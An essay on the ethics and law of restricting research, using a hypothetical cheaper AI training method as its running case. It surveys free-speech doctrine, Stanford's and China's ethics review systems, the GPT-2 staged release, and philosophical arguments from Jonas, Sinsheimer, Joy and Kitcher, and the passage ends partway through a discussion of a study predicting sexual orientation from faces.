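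Mark and Scher distinguish between algorithms and weights. Algorithms are procedures for training or running a model, which engineers write down, discuss and improve. Weights are the numbers inside a trained model, and a large model may have trillions of them. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, because people use them to communicate ideas. They draw on the Bernstein and Junger cases, in which federal courts treated the readable source code of encryption software as a form of speech. They think weights probably fall outside the protection, because nobody discusses a model number by number and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine.

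A paper explaining the cheaper training method would therefore be protected. If the government classified the method as secret and forbade its publication, Mark and Scher expect that a court would treat this as a classic prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A federal court accepted such a claim in 1979, when it stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but no higher court ruled on the case. The government could point to what nuclear weapons had already done. Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI in September 2025, and they found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human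 survival.

The cheaper method would be an especially hard case for the government, because it is so many steps from any misuse that the harm would be neither direct nor immediate.

A licence for releasing models would have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher would have the licensing agency follow clear standards, decide promptly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal and accept review by a court. The government would need a compelling interest and narrowly drawn rules if judges found that the licensing rules targeted the content of speech, but an important interest would be enough if they found the rules neutral about content. To show that a future danger can count as compelling, Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government bar an organisation from training designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution, without proof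 that the groups were about to attack the United States.

On Mark and Scher's reading, American law resembles the free-inquiry position, since it protects publishing an idea more strongly than releasing a product. They also expect academic research to receive firmer protection than commercial research. These are predictions, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Their analysis concerns publication and release, and a ban on experiments would raise a different question. Marchant and Pope describe constitutional protection for research itself as untested and highly uncertain. The researcher might have a strong right to describe her method but a much weaker right to rent the computers she needs to test it.

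### Chilling effects

A restriction can also stop work that it permits, because people abandon that work for fear of punishment. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Kempner, Perlis and Merz looked for such effects in a study published as "Forbidden Knowledge" in *Science* in 2005. After ten pilot interviews, they conducted 41 long interviews with researchers at prestigious American university departments, in fields ranging from neuroscience and genetics to sociology, drug and alcohol abuse, and computer science.

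Nearly half of the researchers felt constrained by formal controls such as government regulations and university or journal guidelines, though they generally agreed that these offered important protection. They felt informal constraints more strongly. Often they learned that a subject was off limits only when activists, journalists, politicians or colleagues attacked a study, and 42 percent said their own work had been a target.

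The sample was small and came from elite departments. Kempner and her colleagues chose varied fields to learn what kinds of experience researchers have, so the 42 percent is not a reliable estimate for scientists in general. People may also misjudge why they dropped a project. But the study shows that some scientists avoid work that no law forbids. This is a problem for Marchant and Pope's recommendation of peer pressure and professional norms as gentler alternatives to legislation. An unwritten norm can deter more research than a statute, and a scientist can't look up exactly what it forbids or challenge it in court.

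The Dickey Amendment is a written rule that had this effect. In 1996 Congress barred the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury-prevention funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The wording did not forbid research, but Congress also cut the agency's budget by about 2.6 million dollars, the amount it had spent on studying gun injuries the year before. The CDC largely stopped funding such studies, and Congress did not clarify until 2018 that research was allowed.

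Universities and foundations could still pay for studies, so New Humanist overstates the loss when it puts it at 20 years of research. It also calls the CDC's caution a misinterpretation of the law, but the budget cut makes that caution look more like a fair guess about what Congress would punish. Whether or not the CDC misread the law, a ban on advocacy deterred research for two decades.

A vague rule on AI could do something similar. People who test models for dangerous abilities sometimes have to draw those abilities out to measure them. If a law prohibited "research that makes AI more dangerous", the testers' lawyers might well advise them to stop, even if legislators had meant to encourage such tests.

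Douglas takes this as a reason to write restrictions carefully. She thinks scientific communities can sometimes stop considering a kind of research if the restriction is explicit, precise and open to challenge. In the 1770s, after decades of charlatans, the French Académie des Sciences refused to hear more papers on perpetual motion machines, although some protested that this violated open inquiry. Everybody knew what the academy had excluded, so a physicist studying engines had no reason to worry.

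### When a result cannot be contained

The main objection to regulating only uses is that some knowledge may be impossible to control once it exists. Governments can regulate a use if they have time to notice it and some means of stopping it. They can inspect a factory or recall a car, but they can't recall a short description of a method that thousands of people have copied. If one user in a million could then cause a catastrophe, punishing that person afterwards would do little to make up for it.

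*Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (2018) discusses experiments that give viruses new and possibly more dangerous properties. It considers the claim that scientists should be free to choose their questions regardless of practical benefit, and responds that preventing a pandemic arguably matters more than knowledge for its own sake. A defender of free inquiry can agree and still deny that a ban would prevent a pandemic.

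One argument against forbidding a line of inquiry is that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is Best Left to Researchers*, an essay on a libertarian website, applies this reasoning to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the trained model and its data because it feared that people would use the model to spread fake news. The essay describes GPT-2 as a normal development in its field that others could repeat with some time and computing power, so withholding it would make such a model only slightly harder to obtain. It still supports being somewhat selective about access, because a short delay forces researchers to think about the implications of their work. It mainly argues that researchers should make these decisions because policymakers move too slowly.

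This reply is a good argument against trying to suppress an idea forever, but a weaker one against trying to delay it. If rivals would take two years to find the cheaper training method, governments could use that time to prepare, perhaps by changing a law that relies on a fixed computing threshold. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses the time and how many other people are close to the same idea.

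Defenders of free inquiry also argue that ignorance is dangerous. Marchant and Pope point out that the biology that might help someone make a weapon may also provide the best diagnostic tests and treatments, including for natural epidemics. Stopping the research would then leave people more exposed to an attack by someone who ignored the ban. This argument is persuasive where the defence can be ready in time. But a vaccine that takes a year to make does little against a disease that crosses the world in a month, and some dangerous discoveries may have no matching defence.

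A third answer is to regulate a later step that governments can still control. Instructions for a nuclear weapon are of limited use without uranium or plutonium, as is a training method without a large number of specialised chips. While training a powerful model takes expensive hardware, a government could regulate the companies that run the largest computers and leave the researcher free to publish. However, her discovery would weaken that control. If training costs fell tenfold, and then tenfold again, the government would have to monitor far more computers to detect the same models.

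## The case for reviewing projects and publications one by one

Supporters of project review would not forbid any question in advance, but would let a committee change, delay or refuse a particular project or paper. They can accept much of Marchant and Pope's case against bans, because legislators have to define dangerous research years ahead, while a committee can judge an actual plan.

A committee can also tailor conditions to one project, which a statute could hardly do. How well this works depends largely on what happens when the committee objects.

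### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has run an Ethics and Society Review since 2020. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces the idea to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz, who remarked that institutional review boards do not cover risks to society (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*). Most AI research at Stanford does not need approval from such a board, but researchers do need money, so the founders attached the new review to grants from the university's AI institute.

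Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how it works:

1. Applicants add a statement to their grant proposal, usually a page or more. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains what the applicants will do about them.
2. The institute judges scientific merit as usual and passes on only the proposals it wants to fund.
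3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. They score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
4. The panel either recommends funding or asks the applicants to respond to its comments, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which then releases the money. The institute keeps the final decision, so the panel can advise against a grant but cannot veto it.

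The exchange with applicants takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. One team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. The team recognised that oppressive employers might use it to spy on staff, but offered only a general promise to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, the team agreed to explain the sensor's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this commitment, although it would not bind a company that copied the sensor.

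The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and it eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All of them were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design. Because so few people answered, the 95 percent confidence interval Stanford University gives for that figure is wide, from 37 to 77 percent. Four of the sixteen researchers who gave interviews could name something concrete they had changed. One had rewritten the project's main research question to put privacy first.

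The survey is decent evidence that researchers found the review useful, but much weaker evidence that it made their work safer. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's attitudes beforehand. A few people had applied to the programme because of the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over 67 million dollars of research funding. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61 percent of the institute's projects. One team planned software to predict whether new chemicals were toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The team offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The review had spotted a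 serious danger early, but after consulting federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The review's staff began to write their own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

### China's national system of ethics committees

A researcher whom the Stanford panel turns down can look for money elsewhere, but China's rules apply whoever is paying. In spring 2026 ten government bodies issued the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), which extend general rules on ethics review from 2023. The earlier rules already required review of AI models that can manipulate public opinion and of highly autonomous systems that could endanger life, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

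The 2026 measures cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do such work must set up an ethics committee, which must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a committee, or with one that isn't capable of doing the review, can commission a review from an outside service centre.

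SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, a summary written for European standards bodies, gives the typical size of a committee as at least five members. The measures require five members to attend a meeting, but they refer to the 2023 rules for the committee's composition, and those rules set a minimum of seven members.

Before a project starts, its head must submit a plan that covers the algorithms, data sources and expected uses, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. It can approve the project, approve it after changes, or refuse it, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The Chinese text, reproduced by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, is stricter, because it requires another review of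 any project that needs changes. Applicants have three working days to appeal to the same committee or centre that decided against them.

Three kinds of project also need a second review, by experts whom a ministry or provincial government selects:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, apps and other systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
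- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

These experts have 30 days to check whether the first decision was reasonable and followed the rules. The committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. It must recheck approved projects, usually at least once a year, or every six months for those in the three categories, and it can suspend or stop them.

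A project may be able to skip the second review if China's rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media already require registration or approval and take ethics into account. This could exempt many commercial chatbots. The measures contain no penalties of their own, but anyone who breaks them faces investigation and punishment under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

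The researcher with the cheaper training method might need her own committee's approval, but she would probably not face the second review. The three categories describe what particular systems do, and her method could help train almost any system. An app that influences opinion would then get more scrutiny than a discovery that makes all such apps cheaper to build.

It is too early to judge the system by its results. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot in selected provinces to work out how to put the reviews into practice, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported.

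### Deciding what to publish

Reviewers who see a finished paper can judge actual results instead of a forecast. In 2011 and 2012, biologists disagreed over whether to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Some AI conferences, including NeurIPS, now have ethics reviewers look at submissions.

The best-known early case in AI is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. In a staged release, a developer publishes a weaker version of a model first, so that people can watch for misuse before the stronger versions come out. According to Hagendorff's *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, versions with 355 million and 774 million in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

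Meanwhile, partner universities studied how easily the model's writing could fool people, and OpenAI looked for signs of misuse but found little. Hagendorff doubts that this was reassuring, because OpenAI mostly watched online communities and could not see what people were planning in private. Other groups were also catching up. In August, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-sized model, about three months before OpenAI did. The staged release therefore delayed public access to a comparable model by roughly six months. OpenAI was also reviewing its own product, and no outside committee could have told it to wait longer or publish sooner.

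Hagendorff wanted the field to agree on criteria for such decisions. He lists five main ones, and the table shows how they apply to the cheaper training method.

| Criterion | The cheaper training method |
|---|---|
| How much harm could follow, from a few people affected to a whole society | Possibly a great deal, depending on the models that people train with it |
| How soon the harm could come | Not immediately, since someone must first train a model |
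| How easily people can get what they need | Not easily, because chips are expensive, but the method itself lowers the cost |
| How much skill misuse requires | A lot, unless someone releases ready-made software |
| Whether anyone would foresee or notice the misuse | Doubtful, since a model trained cheaply may look like any other |

He also asks how likely the harm is, whether it would be permanent, whether anyone could trace its source and whether victims could get redress. The criteria help reviewers ask sensible questions, but he doesn't say how to weigh the answers against each other, so two reviewers could agree on every row of this table and still disagree about whether to publish.

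Reviewers can also limit how much detail is published. Hagendorff describes a scale of disclosure that starts with the bare idea and moves up through an outline of the program, a detailed paper, the trained model and the source code to a finished product. For example, the makers of Pluribus, a program that beats professional poker players, published an outline but withheld the code to avoid harming the poker community and online poker companies. Withholding code would do less to keep the cheaper training method from spreading, since a skilled team could probably write its own from a detailed paper.

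Hagendorff acknowledges that reviewing publications has weaknesses. Scientists can post a paper online without any review, and companies need not submit their work to a journal. Researchers who withhold a result lose some of the credit for it and make it harder for others to check. A laboratory may also withhold a model partly for the publicity. He thinks restricting foundational machine learning research is misguided because that research has so many uses, and he would limit only very specific kinds of applied work.

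Some of these weaknesses are reasons to review projects earlier. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues for considering misuse from the start of a project, with help from checklists, and gives research ethics committees an important part in the assessment. A warning is more useful at that stage because the researchers can still change what they build. But it also relies more on guesswork, so a later review is still needed.

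### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

AI researchers took many of their ideas about publication from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the developer, waits for a fix and then publishes. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this custom may not suit AI. They think publication can help both attackers and defenders, and that the balance between them varies by field.

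The questions about attackers are whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. For defenders, the questions are how many more people would work on a defence after publication, whether a good defence is possible, and how hard it would be to spread. The case for publishing is often strong for software flaws, since a company can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers within days. It is weaker for a new way to make a biological virus more dangerous, because vaccines take far longer to make and distribute.

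AI research falls at different places on this range. A paper that shows how to trick a spam filter may help the filter's makers fix it. A paper on producing convincing fake messages describes a way to exploit human trust, which nobody can repair with an update. The cheaper training method doesn't fit the security model well, because it exposes no flaw to repair. It would make AI models cheaper for attackers and defenders alike, so the effect of publishing it depends on which of them gains more from better models.

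This is a strong objection to a single rule for the whole field, whether to publish everything or to withhold anything risky. Reviewers could also act on it by asking who would build a defence and how long it would take, then setting the length of a delay accordingly.

In 2026 the largest American developers mostly let customers use their strongest models over the internet and do not publish the weights. Hagendorff described this arrangement in 2019 as a way to restrict access while keeping a model available. The developer can limit how often customers use the model, forbid some uses and cut off customers who break the terms. Other developers, including several in China, publish weights that anyone can download, and so give up most of that control.

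Developers also keep methods secret. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the training method and cited both competition and safety. A company that found a way to cut training costs tenfold would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, even if nobody there worried about misuse. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive was decisive.

### Do committees approve nearly everything?

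The Stanford review can be criticized for supporting all 41 proposals in its first year. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that a process with no power to stop anything encourages "ethics laundering", in which an institution treats the paperwork as proof that it has behaved responsibly. They focus mainly on military uses of AI and propose a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication.

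They support this with a simple mathematical model. Responsibility is split among *n* people or bodies, each of which coordinates with the others with probability *α*. The enforceable share of responsibility is then *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*, or about 13 percent when *n* is 6 and *α* is 0.95. They assume that a veto raises this share to 100 percent, but a real veto committee might be timid, badly informed or controlled by the people it is supposed to check.

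Defenders of the Stanford review can reply that the approval rate is a poor measure because applicants change their plans before the panel decides, and some do so before it starts reading. One engineer described a team that spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to look foolish in front of the reviewers. Rejection is also meant to be rare. Stanford HAI says that if the available safeguards are too weak for the level of risk, the panel tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

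This is a fair answer for projects with problems that researchers can fix, such as unrepresentative data, but less convincing for the rare project that nobody can make safe. At least one panel member wanted to veto several proposals in the first year, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that person was too strict or the others too lenient. Stanford could learn more by giving the same proposals to separate panels, or by slipping in a few invented ones that any careful reader should refuse.

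The researchers were surprisingly open to a stronger panel. Of the 26 who answered a question about whether it should be able to reject proposals, 20 agreed at least somewhat that it should, and one disagreed. In interviews, some engineers were more hesitant. One thought that worries about a project's outcome could make it more important to study.

Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers. They propose that reviewers also look back at studies afterwards. A committee could then learn how accurate its forecasts were. Retrospective review cannot undo a release, however, so it would do more to improve later decisions than to protect people from the first mistake.

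### Review as a tool of political control

A committee strong enough to stop dangerous work could also stop work that a government dislikes. This is a practical concern in China, where "public order" is one of the grounds for review and systems that can influence public opinion go to experts whom the authorities select. In its introduction to the August 2025 draft, CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* described one purpose of review as confirming that AI does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". That phrase is CSET's interpretation and does not come from the final measures, but a committee could plausibly use the final text to refuse a tool that helped citizens organise a protest.

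Chinese supporters describe the measures differently. Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, told Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, that oversight should vary with risk and tolerate prudent innovation. Reviewing projects for their influence over opinion is also reasonable, since a system that manipulates voters could do harm in any country. A government that wants to suppress a project usually has other ways to do it, so abolishing ethics committees would not make Chinese research free. Still, a committee can make a political refusal look like an ethical one, which may make the refusal harder to challenge.

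Any government that pays for research, not only China's, could try to influence what its reviewers approve. The usual protection is to have independent experts review the work. In *America's research engine is not a political machine* (The Stanford Daily, 2026), science professors at Stanford defend the system in which panels of such experts help American agencies choose which projects to fund. A committee can stay independent more easily if it has narrow written grounds for refusal, must publish its reasons and does not hear appeals against its own decisions. Sahoo and colleagues similarly want vetoes to depend on thresholds set in advance, with an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation.

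Bernstein and colleagues answer more simply that researchers at Stanford remain free to find other funding. They admit this would be less reassuring if such reviews became widespread. That freedom also limits what the review can prevent. If the Stanford panel objected to the cheaper training method, the researcher could continue the work at a company. A national committee could prevent that, but it could also block research that embarrassed the government.

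## The moral arguments for leaving some questions unpursued

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that researchers should sometimes leave a question alone, however good the plan for studying it. This goes further than a committee's usual reason for refusing a project, which is an objection to a particular plan that the applicant can replace with a better one. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher imagines an easy case, in which research would show how to cook broccoli, bananas and bluefish into an explosion far bigger than the one at Hiroshima. Even people devoted to free inquiry might agree that nobody should do this research, because the only use for its results would be terrible. But they would probably add that real research is hardly ever like this, since its consequences are too hard to predict.

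Hans Jonas, Robert Sinsheimer, Bill Joy and Kitcher each tried to show that some actual research is wrong to pursue. They disagree about where the harm comes from, so critics have to deny a different premise in each case.

### Experiments that act on the world

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, claimed that the technology of the previous fifty years or so had put ethics on a new footing. In 1976, while biologists were arguing over recombinant DNA, he applied this idea to research in an article called "Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest". His argument runs roughly as follows:

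1. People deserve complete freedom of thought because thinking alone does nothing to anyone else.
2. Modern scientists do more than think. They find things out by acting on the world, in ways that can affect other people.
3. Society may restrict actions that affect other people.
4. So the complete freedom that people deserve in their thinking does not extend to modern research.

An astronomer can watch a planet without changing it, but some experiments change the world regardless of what researchers learn from them. A biologist who makes a new microbe to see how it behaves has already added that microbe to the world. Similarly, a company that tests a persuasive chatbot on the public has already tried to persuade people.

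Critics can deny that premise 2 holds for all research, because a mathematician working on a proof affects nobody. Others, such as Handler, accept the premise and conclude that freedom to inquire must include freedom to experiment.

A bigger problem is that Jonas's argument mostly supports limits on method, which careful defenders of free inquiry already accept. If the researcher with the cheaper training method tries it on small models in her own laboratory, her experiments hardly affect anyone outside it. A critic could still object to how people will later use her results, but that objection doesn't depend on her having acted on the world to get them.

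Jonas did worry about later effects. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when the future of humanity is at stake, people should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. This rule is hard to apply when both choices have bad forecasts. For example, stopping virus research might prevent an accidental epidemic but might leave people without a vaccine in a natural one.

### Discoveries that society may not handle well

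The biologist Robert Sinsheimer emphasized the later effects of research in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, a 1976 essay for the California Institute of Technology's magazine. He returned to the subject in the journal *Daedalus* in 1978. His colleagues were not used to such questions. In *Limiting science*, published in the same issue of *Daedalus*, David Baltimore described molecular biology as having grown up in "almost complete permissiveness", with scientists setting their own priorities.

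Sinsheimer's argument has five steps:

1. Society will adopt almost any discovery that brings pleasure, profit or military strength, often very quickly.
2. It lacks both the means and the will to prevent harmful uses.
3. In a few cases, the likely uses of a discovery would do more harm than good.
4. Scientists share responsibility for the uses they can foresee.
5. So scientists should leave those few discoveries unmade, at least for now.

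He called it "very largely a cop-out" for scientists to say that only society is responsible for how it uses their findings. He also doubted that anyone would like living in a society with enough control to block every harmful application, or that science would thrive there. On this view, restraint by a few scientists could be less intrusive than policing everyone who might use their work.

Sinsheimer gave four examples. He feared that contact with a far more intelligent species would crush the human spirit, and science in particular, once scientists realised that somebody already knew the answers. Cheaper ways to separate isotopes, a step in making nuclear fuel, would make electricity slightly cheaper and bombs far easier to build. A simple way to choose a baby's sex could unbalance the population. He also asked whether research on ageing aimed to abolish it, and whether that was a good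 idea. He admitted that these might be "personal crotchets", and two of them do seem to depend heavily on taste, since many people would be delighted to meet a more intelligent species or to age more slowly.

Sinsheimer was right to fear what would happen if parents could choose the sex of their babies. Several countries, including China and India, later had far more boys than girls at birth, mostly because parents used ultrasound scans to learn the sex of a fetus and then aborted girls. But doctors had developed ultrasound for other medical purposes, so stopping research on sex selection would not have prevented the imbalance.

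This counts against premise 3, or at least against the idea that scientists can tell in advance which cases it covers. *The Moral Responsibility of the Scientist*, a reply to a 1975 note by Robert Hoffman, argues that researchers may claim freedom of inquiry only if their discoveries do not harm humanity. It concedes to Hoffman that nobody can be certain of an inquiry's outcome beforehand. However, restricting an inquiry shouldn't require certainty, since people restrict drunk driving without knowing which drivers will crash.

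Defenders of regulated use deny premise 2 instead. But two of them, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga, also cite David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. People can shape a technology easily when it is new, but they do not yet understand its effects, and by the time they do, it has become hard to control. This dilemma supports Sinsheimer's argument because a government that waits for evidence of harm may act too late, but it also weakens his argument because early restraint relies on poor information.

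His most useful suggestion may be that restraint could mean "guidance and pacing, not eternal prohibition". He wanted the ability to predict a danger to stay in proportion to the ability to avert it. Otherwise, doctors might learn to tell patients about a coming disease long before they could treat it. He also wanted scientists to get better at predicting the consequences of their interventions before the interventions grew too large.

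The cheaper training method resembles his isotope example, since both reduce the cost of something that people can use well or badly. But isotope separation has a few main uses, whereas a cheap AI model has thousands, so the benefits she would give up are much harder to dismiss.

### Mass harm by knowledge alone

Sinsheimer wrote mainly about what a whole society would do with a discovery. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, was more afraid of individuals. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and wrote the essay for the magazine *Wired*. He argued:

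1. Genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which means building things from individual atoms and molecules, will let a person or small group cause mass destruction without rare materials or large facilities.
2. Some of the things they make will copy themselves, so that a single accident or attack could spread out of control.
3. Once such knowledge gets out, nobody can take it back.
4. Defences would come too late, or would be at least as dangerous as the threat.
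5. So people should limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy called leaving some questions unpursued "relinquishment." He contrasted the new technologies with nuclear weapons, whose makers needed materials that almost nobody could get. If a weapon needs only knowledge, safety depends on the intentions of everybody who has that knowledge.

The chance of a disaster depends heavily on how many people are able to cause one. If *n* people can each cause a disaster, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in ten million, the yearly chance is about 0.01 percent with a thousand such people. With a million people who are individually no more malicious, it is about 9.5 percent, and the chance over ten years is about 63 percent.

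Some of Joy's forecasts were too early. He thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything and copy themselves, would quite likely come within twenty years, and it did not. AI does not yet fit premise 1, because training a large model still takes a huge number of chips. But copying a trained model is much easier, and each large drop in training costs brings AI a little closer to the situation Joy described.

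Many critics of relinquishment reply that careful scientists would obey a ban while reckless actors, such as a hostile government or an unscrupulous company, carried on. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future (2000)*, a reply to Joy published within weeks, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already thought hard about the subject.

This reply is strong when the concern is a rival government with its own laboratories, but weaker when it is the lone attacker who worried Joy most. A lone attacker will usually copy published work instead of making a discovery, and may have nothing to copy if careful scientists stop. A ban that did not bind rival governments could still reduce the danger from lone attackers, although it might increase the danger from those governments by giving them a lead.

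Another common reply is that relinquishment means giving up defences, which amounts to denying premise 4. Joy had considered one such defence, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposed shield of protective nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the living world. He objected that the shield might attack the living world itself, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He thought shields against dangerous robots or engineered organisms would have similar problems.

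Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, was more hopeful. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he pointed out that computer viruses also copy themselves, and that defenders had mostly kept them in check. He supported giving up specific technologies, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, while continuing the broader research. The comparison with computer viruses is only partly reassuring, since vaccines spread far more slowly than software repairs. But Joy's claim that defences cannot work is also too sweeping, because some dangers are easier to defend against than others.

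Joy thought that enforcing relinquishment would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and in laboratories, and that these would intrude on privacy and on companies' secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strong ethical code, like a doctor's oath, and to report violations even if they suffered for it. His ban would therefore work only if scientists took that code more seriously than most take the existing ones.

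### Research that hurts the people it studies

Kitcher's own argument does not require a weapon or an accident. He considers research into whether women, or members of some minority, are naturally less suited to certain social roles. His argument, slightly simplified, is:

1. The group is already worse off, partly because people used to believe that its members were naturally inferior, and many still half believe it.
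2. If the research seems to support the old belief, the group will suffer. If it seems to refute the belief, the group's position will hardly improve.
3. The evidence will probably be inconclusive.
4. Most people will nevertheless treat it as strong support for the old belief.
5. People should not do things that they can expect to make the worst-off even worse off.
6. So researchers should not pursue the question.

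Premises 3 and 4 concern probabilities. In Kitcher's version, a careful judge who saw the evidence would give the old belief a probability of about 0.5, but most members of the society would put it close to 1. Suppose that reviving the belief would lower the group's well-being by 100 units, that refuting it would leave their well-being unchanged, and that the public has an 80 percent chance of misreading the evidence. The expected effect on the group is then 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0, or −80. Even an honest researcher could do this harm. Clear evidence for equality might prevent it, but Kitcher thinks such evidence is unlikely on these subjects.

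He is fairly confident about the bias. He points to a pattern that began with the nineteenth-century scientists who measured skulls: a claim of natural inequality wins wide acceptance, critics slowly expose its flaws, people suspend judgement for a while, and a new version appears. He is less confident about premise 2 and says that sociologists would need to do much more work to establish it.

Defenders of free inquiry may reply that such an argument would have stopped Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher answers that the public was biased against those two because they challenged what nearly everyone believed. People who claim to have found racial differences in intelligence also present themselves as rebels, but he thinks many people privately share their view while denying it in public. Their evidence may therefore be accepted too easily.

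Another reply is that free inquiry is valuable as a general practice, even if it sometimes does harm. Kitcher compares this to keeping promises, which a sensible person can do in general while still breaking one when keeping it would clearly do serious harm. Scientists could likewise drop only clearly harmful inquiries, giving research the benefit of any doubt. He also denies that a duty to seek truth outweighs the duty to protect people who are already badly off, especially when the research has little prospect of finding the truth.

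Kitcher also thinks that John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century work *On Liberty* gives little support to people who defend unrestricted inquiry. Mill defended free discussion mainly because people need it to choose how to live. If some research makes members of a group doubt their own worth, it may reduce their freedom to make that choice, so Kitcher thinks Mill's principles can count against it.

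Critics have attacked the argument's premises rather than its logic. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* concludes that some key premises are unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* draws on the philosopher Helen Longino's view that scientists can overcome bias by criticising one another's hypotheses and background assumptions. If she is right, the bias in premise 4 might not last. But a group can suffer in the meantime, and a correction in a journal may never reach the people who read about the original finding. Aikin and Talisse also find Kitcher's proposal inadequate, and offer norms for communicating controversial findings. That seems sensible, since much of the harm in his argument comes from how the public understands the evidence.

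Kitcher thinks that a scientist may have a duty to refrain from the research, but that a government ban would be wrong because it would probably make the prejudice worse. If a child asked why nobody may study racial differences, a plausible answer would be that everyone knows what the research would find. Opponents of the ban could also pose as heirs of Galileo. Kitcher expects that withdrawing public money would have a similar effect, and he worries that publishing his own argument might too.

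That leaves the decision with the scientists, but he does not expect them to stop either. The people most attracted to such research are also the most likely to deny that the public is biased or to believe that their new method avoids the old mistakes. So his argument might show that some research is wrong without giving a reliable way to prevent it.

### Predicting sexual orientation from faces

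In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published a study that many people thought should never have been done. They used 35,326 photographs of white men and women from an American dating website, where users said which sex they wanted to meet. An existing face-recognition program turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model used those numbers to predict whether the person was gay.

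Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time. It scored 71 percent on the equivalent task for women. Human judges scored 61 percent for men and 54 percent for women, and guessing would have scored 50 percent. With five photographs of each person, the model scored 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women.

Choosing which of two people is gay is much easier than finding gay people in a crowd. In the study's test on 1,000 men, about 7 percent of whom were gay, only 47 of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay were gay.

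Wang and Kosinski connected their findings to a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. They also presented the study as a warning that companies and governments could already make such predictions with widely available tools.

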